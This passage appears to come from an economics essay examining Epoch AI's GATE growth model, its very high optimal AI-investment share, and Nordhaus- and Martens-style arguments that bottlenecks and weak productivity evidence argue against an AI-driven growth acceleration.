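2. The planner splits this compute between training and running AI. A larger training run lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. AI can do about 10% of tasks at the start, and after a threshold each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds roughly another 15%.
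3. The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on the automated tasks. Their work combines with human labour and ordinary capital to produce output.
4. The planner reinvests part of the higher output, and the loop starts again.

*GATE* assumes by default that AI can do every task once effective training compute reaches about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, a figure based on Cotra's biological anchors. That is 150 billion times GPT-4's compute, but the defaults also allow better software to improve efficiency by up to 10,000 times, and letting models work longer on a task can replace a further factor of about 300. With both at their maximum, the raw training compute needed is about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 1.6 steps beyond GPT-6 Astra. A cluster that could complete this training in 100 days would cost $17 trillion at New Carlisle's price, or 13% of world output. The 3 × 10³⁶ figure is a guess, and *GATE* allows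 anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP of effective compute.

### What share the model invests, and why it is so large

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that the best AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion under their model's default settings. That is 24% of world output, about thirty times the share that companies are investing in 2026. Investing this much before AI produces much of value is optimal in the model because AI is expected to produce so much later. By the time AI can do 30% of tasks, output in the model may be growing by more than 20% a year. Growth above 30% requires AI to do 50% to 70% of tasks.

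In reality, a sudden order for $25 trillion of chips would mostly raise their price. *GATE* includes this through adjustment costs, which increase steeply with the speed of expansion. If *x* is the number of new chips bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default formula makes total spending proportional to:

(1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1

Doubling the stock in one year then costs ten times as much per chip as expanding it very slowly, and quadrupling it costs a hundred times as much. Suppose purchases add 150% to the stock each year, roughly the recent pace. Spending thirty times as much would bring in only 2.8 times as many chips that year, which is a quarter of a step, compared with 0.8 of a step at constant prices. A much higher ceiling share could therefore add little compute at first. The fourth power in the formula is a judgement, though the two-year timescale comes from data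 on how long chip factories take to build.

Uncertainty reduces the share itself. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would go all the way. Both possibilities look identical until AI reaches 30%, so the planner has to invest before it can find out which is true. They also made research look ten times less productive, since companies can't collect all the benefits of their discoveries. Together these changes cut the initial investment from 24% of output to about 15%, with uncertainty accounting for almost all of the reduction. (In its *Impact Report 2025*, Epoch AI describes the model as reinvesting over a fifth of output even under uncertainty, without giving the settings.)

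Three assumptions largely explain why even the cautious figure is so high. The first is that any task can be automated with enough compute. The second is that software can then do the task as well as a person, even if the task is laying bricks. Epoch AI acknowledged on the page introducing the model, *GATE* (2025), that robots would be necessary in practice and that omitting them makes some predictions unrealistic. The third is that investment is set by a planner who counts every gain to consumers for decades and never has to borrow. A company can count only what it expects to collect, and its lenders want their money back within a few years. Uncertainty about automation lowers the model's estimate by less than half. Replacing the planner with competing companies could lower it by far more, but the model can't show by how much.

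Potlogea and Ho see the gap between the model's optimum and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little, but they admit that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. Such errors seem more likely to explain most of the gap. Investors have been willing to fund projects with a plausible return, including Anthropic's $50 billion plan, so a thirtyfold gap suggests that they reject the premise of early, widespread automation or don't expect to collect the gains from it.

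### The case against an acceleration

A technology can improve very quickly without speeding up the whole economy. When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but if they don't buy enough to make up for the fall in price, computing takes a smaller share of their spending. A larger share then goes to things that improve slowly, such as nursing and haircuts, and overall growth depends increasingly on how fast those improve. The economist William Baumol called the rising relative cost of such services "cost disease". Martens applies William Nordhaus's later version of this idea to the rising cost of AI.

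Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology could push growth past a point after which it would keep accelerating. He concluded that this depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. In one of his simulations, described in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, information technology replaces labour fairly easily and capital becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth then accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant, because production relies increasingly on capital, which earns a growing share of income.

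An economy on that path should already show signs of it, and Nordhaus tested for six. Productivity growth, for example, should have been speeding up, but it had been slowing down. Four of the six trends were in the wrong direction. Martens reports that the other two, a rising share of capital in output and a rising share of information technology in capital, barely pass. At the rates Nordhaus found, any acceleration was at least a century away. He also found no clear evidence that falling prices for phones, computers and telecoms had raised those industries' share of GDP.

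The productivity gains researchers have measured from AI are also small compared with what a higher ceiling would require. Martens cites one experiment in which AI assistance made call-centre staff 10% more productive, and economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.5% over a decade. An extra 0.5% of world output is about $640 billion a year, less than companies are investing in AI in 2026. Goldman Sachs' economists expected nearly 10%, or about $13 trillion a year, which would justify much more investment, but still not a quarter of world output every year. Martens adds that companies have to reorganise before a new technology pays off, so the costs come before the gains. Much of the gain may also come from small, cheap models, which would raise output without giving anyone a reason to pay for a larger training run.

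Tasks that AI can't do are a further obstacle, because most work is useful only in combination with other work. A law firm that drafts contracts instantly still has to wait for the client to read them. *GATE* includes this effect in its production formula. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for 30% of tasks and none for the rest, while ordinary capital stays the same. The formula gives a 1.4-fold rise in output if the displaced workers do nothing else, or 1.8-fold if they all move to the remaining tasks. With the tightest bottlenecks the model allows, the gain is between 5% and 32%.

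These gains happen only once, even with unlimited AI labour. Spread over ten years, the default figures of 1.4- and 1.8-fold come to about 4% to 6% a year. *GATE* gets growth rates above 20% because the planner's enormous spending automates more tasks within a few years and also adds ordinary capital. If automation spreads only as fast as most companies adopt new technology, the same formula gives much slower growth.

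### Replies, and which has to come first

An obvious weakness of Nordhaus's tests, which Martens himself points out, is that the data are from before generative AI. Spending on AI has since grown much faster than spending on information technology did in the past. The tests also cover technologies that helped people work, while the labour-income argument is about one that replaces them. If AI could do nearly everything, including research and the automation of further tasks, growth would accelerate under Nordhaus's own framework. The call-centre study measured an early assistant working alongside a person, so it is little evidence about an AI system that does the whole job. Martens's evidence ends in 2024, before most of the progress in AI agents.

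Potlogea and Ho respond to the objection about bottlenecks by saying they tried to slow growth in the model and mostly failed. Even when investors are uncertain, research is less productive and displaced workers don't move to other jobs, output in the model grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. They add that *GATE* leaves out some things that would speed up growth, such as progress in other technologies. They don't defend the exact numbers, and they call the default result of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

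This is a good reply to anyone who thinks bottlenecks rule out a large acceleration. It is much weaker evidence that one is coming, because every version of the simulation assumes AI will eventually be able to do all tasks. The two sides disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and when, which a growth model takes as an input.

The spending ceiling depends as much on when AI-driven growth arrives as on how large it is. The planner in *GATE* pays for the chips first and gets the growth later, whereas real investors pay in stages and wait for revenue from each stage before funding the next. If AI does speed up the economy, investors will probably have to pay for the clusters that make this possible while the economy is still growing at about 3% a year.
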